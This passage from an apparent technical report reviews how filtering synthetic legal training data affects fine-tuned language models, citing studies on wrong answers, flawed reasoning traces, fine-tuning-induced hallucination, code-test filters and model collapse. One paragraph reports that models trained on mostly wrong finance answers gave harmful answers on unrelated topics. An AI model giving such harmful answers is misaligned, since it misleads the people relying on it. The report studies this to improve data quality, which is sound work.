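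The best test set is therefore a collection of errors that lawyers have found in the developer's own data. Each audit adds a few, and the developer can store them by type, such as invented authority, missing condition or outdated rule. Seeded errors are still useful for types too rare to collect this way. The developer can then measure recall for each type and weight the results by how often that type appeared in the random audits.

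## What filtering does for the trained model

A residual error rate shows how many bad examples remain after filtering, but a developer also needs to know how much they harm the trained model. The model can learn a false rule from them, or learn to make confident statements without support. A stricter filter leaves fewer bad examples, but it may also remove good ones that are unusual or hard to check, leaving the model a narrower set to learn from.

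### Training on false legal answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) directly measured the harm from wrong answers in legal training data in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 legal examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong, either obviously or subtly. An LLM judge then graded each copy's answers to 100 legal questions. The table shows how many answers the judge graded as poor or dangerous.

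| Wrong answers in the training data | Obvious errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 85 |
| 75% | 41 | 10 |
| 50% | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |

These counts don't show the dramatic drop in performance that the paper's abstract warns of when 10% to 25% of the training data is wrong. The number of excellent answers did fall sharply, from 78 for the original GPT-4o to 9 or fewer for every fine-tuned copy. Errors may not be the cause, because no copy was fine-tuned on correct answers alone. Fine-tuning on plainer or shorter answers could have had the same effect.

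The low figures for subtle errors may also be too low. One answer from the model with 90% subtle errors claims that US patents still go to the first person to invent, when they now go to the first to file. A judge without a source can miss errors like this, so some of the zeros may be due to missed errors.

An overall error rate also hides errors that concentrate on one rule. Suppose 2% of 10,000 examples are wrong, and 40 of those 200 give the old version of a recently amended section. If the dataset has no other examples about that section, the model will probably learn the old rule. Errors are therefore worth counting by source passage as well as overall.

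Very bad training data can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The finance models trained on data with 90% wrong answers gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance 22.5% of the time when the errors were obvious and 38.9% when they were subtle. The rate was zero when half the data was correct.

### Training on flawed reasoning

In mathematics, training on wrong reasoning traces does little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. They trained some models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong answers. The models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the others' accuracy on mathematics tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that models mainly learn a way of working from the traces, such as breaking a problem into parts, and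 can still learn it from a trace that contains a local mistake.

Their comparison has a weakness: the correct answers must come disproportionately from easy problems, so practice on harder problems may have made up for some of the errors in the other set. Correctness mattered more in two other studies. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after training on only correct traces and 50.3% after training on only incorrect ones. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) used questions about supplied texts, which are closer to legal work, and found that a model trained only on incorrect traces did significantly worse.

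Reinforcement learning can undo much of the damage from fine-tuning on corrupted data. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) put errors into school mathematics solutions in 360 ways and fine-tuned a small model on each version. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupt. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 60% at every level of corruption. Even fine-tuning on just eight three-line examples with wrong sums before reinforcement learning led to 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone.

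This repair may not work in law. The mathematics problems have known answers to reward, whereas a legal rubric may contain the same false rule as the fine-tuning data. A legal error also carries over to new cases more easily than an arithmetic slip, because a model that learns to treat lateness as bad faith can apply that rule to every landlord.

### Learning to answer without knowing

Training on even true statements can make a model less reliable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect, which Gekhman had found in 2024. They fine-tuned a small model on 16,000 facts, such as the capital of a region, half of which it already knew. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When the training data contained only familiar facts, accuracy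 ended at 96%.

Filtering out false answers can't prevent this, because all the training answers were true. The finding matters for law because much legal training data is meant to teach the model provisions and cases it doesn't know.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with a model's stored facts about similar things. In their tests, invented facts about name-like words caused more forgetting as their number grew, but even a million invented facts about random codes caused almost none. If the model had learned to give an answer whether or not it knew one, the codes should have done similar damage. Case names probably carry this risk of interference, since so many consist of ordinary surnames and company names.

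That experiment counts only mistakes on questions the model could once answer, so it doesn't show whether the model also makes up more answers to questions it never could. It may, given an earlier finding cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses its training data gave to unfamiliar examples. If those responses confidently gave citations without a source, the model learns to do the same.

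The developer can add a source passage to such examples, or include questions that call for a refusal, as SYNTH does. Changing the training method also helps. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from an earlier copy's answers. This reduced the drop in performance on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones.

### Strict and lenient filters for code

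The most detailed study of how strict a filter should be is about programming. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had a model write programming problems, solutions and tests. They used the tests to select solutions, then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the selected solutions. Most of their comparisons used 70,000 solutions, so a stricter filter didn't reduce the amount of training data. The table shows the change in the percentage of benchmark problems that the model solved on its first attempt.

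| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Tests aimed at edge cases instead of basic tests | +3 |
| Tests that also separate rival solutions | +1 more |
| Two tests to pass instead of one | +3 |
| Three or four tests instead of two | Performance falls |
| Pass mark of 70% instead of 100%, basic tests | −0.5 on a hard benchmark |
| Pass mark of 70% instead of 100%, edge-case tests | +1 on a hard benchmark |
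| Correct instead of incorrect solutions to the same problems | +3 |

Correctness clearly helped in the last comparison, which used 41,000 solutions of each kind. But requiring solutions to pass more tests made results worse, apparently because it removed hard problems more often than easy ones. In a separate experiment, a training set with more hard problems beat one with more easy problems by 6 points, even though solutions needed to pass only 60% of their tests.

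Many rejected solutions were also sound. Programmers wrote new tests for 300 solutions. Of the solutions that had failed the basic model-written tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior programmers. Agreement between the model's tests and the experts' tests was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.07. If the 49% and the kappa refer to the same expert tests, about 57% of the accepted solutions were sound, only slightly more than the 49% of rejected ones.

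A filter this weak is unlikely to improve training much. Gureja and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Guha and colleagues in which filtering with model-written tests did not improve on unfiltered data. Better checks may not help either. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024) compared answers with the known correct ones and found no significant benefit, possibly because filtering reduced variety. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) removed failed attempts from records of AI agents at work, which changed the score only from 56.0 to 56.4 on one kind of task. On a harder kind, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 with half the data, though each score has an uncertainty of 2 to 3 points.

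Gureja and colleagues recommend "calibrated verification", meaning good tests with a pass mark somewhat below 100%. They also had two LLM judges choose solutions without running any code. Models trained on the judges' choices did about as well as models trained on solutions selected by edge-case tests, although the two sets of solutions overlapped by only about a third. The judges picked one solution per problem, which probably helped keep hard problems in the data.

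### What carries over to law

Code is the easier case because anyone can rerun a solution, write a better test, and measure the trained model by running its programs. An LLM judge of legal answers may have gaps that nobody notices, and these can also affect the test of the trained model.

Filtering probably removes hard examples in law too. In the German statute pipeline, the reviewer discarded the level 3 stories about twice as often as the simplest pairs, perhaps partly because it failed to follow them. A developer can limit this loss by choosing the best of several answers to each question, so that the hard questions stay in the set.

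The 70% pass mark does not carry over. A program that fails three of ten tests may be correct if the tests are faulty, but a legal answer with three unsupported claims out of ten still teaches those claims. It makes more sense to vary strictness with the reliability of each check. Suppose that a good example brings a benefit $b$, a bad one does harm $h$, and a share $q$ of the flagged examples are really bad. Discarding them pays if

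$$q > \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If a bad example does as much harm as a good one does good, discarding flagged examples helps only when more than half of them are bad. In the batch of 10,000 claims from the previous section, 81% of the support filter's flags were right, but only 34% of the page filter's were, so the developer should discard what the support filter flags and recheck what the page filter flags. If a bad example does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold falls to 20%, and discarding helps in both cases. The benefit $b$ is lower for good examples about common questions, which are easy to replace, than for those about rare provisions, so flagged examples about rare provisions are worth rechecking.

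Giving the less reliable part of an example less weight is another option. Hu and colleagues averaged the training loss separately over the trace and the answer, then combined the two:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{trace}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{answer}}$$

This stops a long trace from outweighing a short answer, and it raised the model's average score from 0.740 to 0.767. A developer who trusts the answers more than the traces could lower $\lambda$, but this experiment doesn't show whether that reduces the harm from flawed reasoning.

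### Repeated rounds of training

Errors can build up when each model writes the training data for the next. Studies in 2024 showed that repeated training on unfiltered output can make a model worse and its output less varied, a problem called model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) showed that even an imperfect verifier can prevent it, both in theory and in experiments that included news summaries.

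Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens over many rounds in a simple case. The model estimates unknown numbers $\theta^*$ that link inputs $x$ to outputs $y$. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the model's estimate converges to $\theta_c$ and inherits any error in it. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the estimate converges but does not change the value it converges to.

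Suppose the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 7 and the verifier's is 11. Over several rounds, the model's estimate may move from 7 to 9, then 10, then 11. It ends up closer to the true value than it began, but less accurate than when it reached 10. A model that began at 9.5 would end up further from the true value than it started.

Language models are far more complicated, but *Spend Wisely* (2025) describes a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. When each round used the same amount of filtered data, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount from round to round made the decline less likely.

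In law, the counterpart of $\theta_c$ is the judge's view of what the law is. In the earlier invented example, a judge that favoured the majority view cut the minority share from 30% to 12.5%. If each new model reproduces the proportions it was trained on and the same judge filters its answers, the share falls to 4.5% after a second round and 1.6% after a third. Using the same judge more strictly wouldn't help, but new information such as recent court opinions or lawyers' corrections might.

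### Legal and medical tests of a filter

There is one small legal comparison with and without a filter. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LawGPT*, generated Chinese legal questions, had a model correct the references and reasoning, and then used a verifier to remove items whose answer didn't follow from them. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on a 4,000-example subset, adding one step at a time. These are the scores before and after adding the verifier:

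| Task | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant statute | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Predicting a prison term, no statute given | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Predicting a prison term, statute given | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Calculating damages in criminal cases | 60.4 | 65.0 |
| Average | 65.6 | 66.6 |

Without the gain in calculating damages, the task most like mathematics, the average would have fallen slightly instead of rising. The table doesn't include repeated runs, so the small changes may be noise. None of the tasks requires a legal argument.

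Larger legal projects don't isolate the filter's effect. Hu and colleagues varied the training loss and the rewards in their ablations, and Kulikov and colleagues rewrote questions while selecting them. In the German pipeline, the questions and the filter changed at the same time.

Medical studies also find small effects. In *MedReason* (2025), keeping only traces that led to correct answers raised the average score by 1.1%. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that a model trained on similarly filtered data performed nearly as well as one trained on the full data and took less training. Both filters relied on known answers.

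### The experiment that would supply the missing figure

A better legal test would start with several candidate answers for each source passage and build four training sets of equal size: answers chosen at random, answers kept by a lenient filter, answers kept by a strict filter, and answers approved by two lawyers. Every set would have the same number of answers per passage, so that the sets differ only in quality. If each lawyer spent 15 minutes reading each answer, approving 2,000 answers would take at least 1,000 hours of lawyers' time.

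The developer would then rebuild the two filtered sets without holding the number of examples per passage constant. Any difference in scores from the first versions would show how much the filter lowers scores by changing the mix of subjects and difficulty. Each set needs several training runs, because chance alone can move a score by a point or two.

The test must also be large. If models answer about 60% of questions correctly, a comparison on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than most of the effects above. With 5,000 questions, the margin falls to about 2 points, and somewhat less if the models tend to fail on the same questions. Lawyers would grade a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some questions should have no answer in the supplied law, to test whether the model invents one, and others should have two defensible answers. The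 gap between the strict filter's model and the lawyers' model would show how much harm the remaining errors do.
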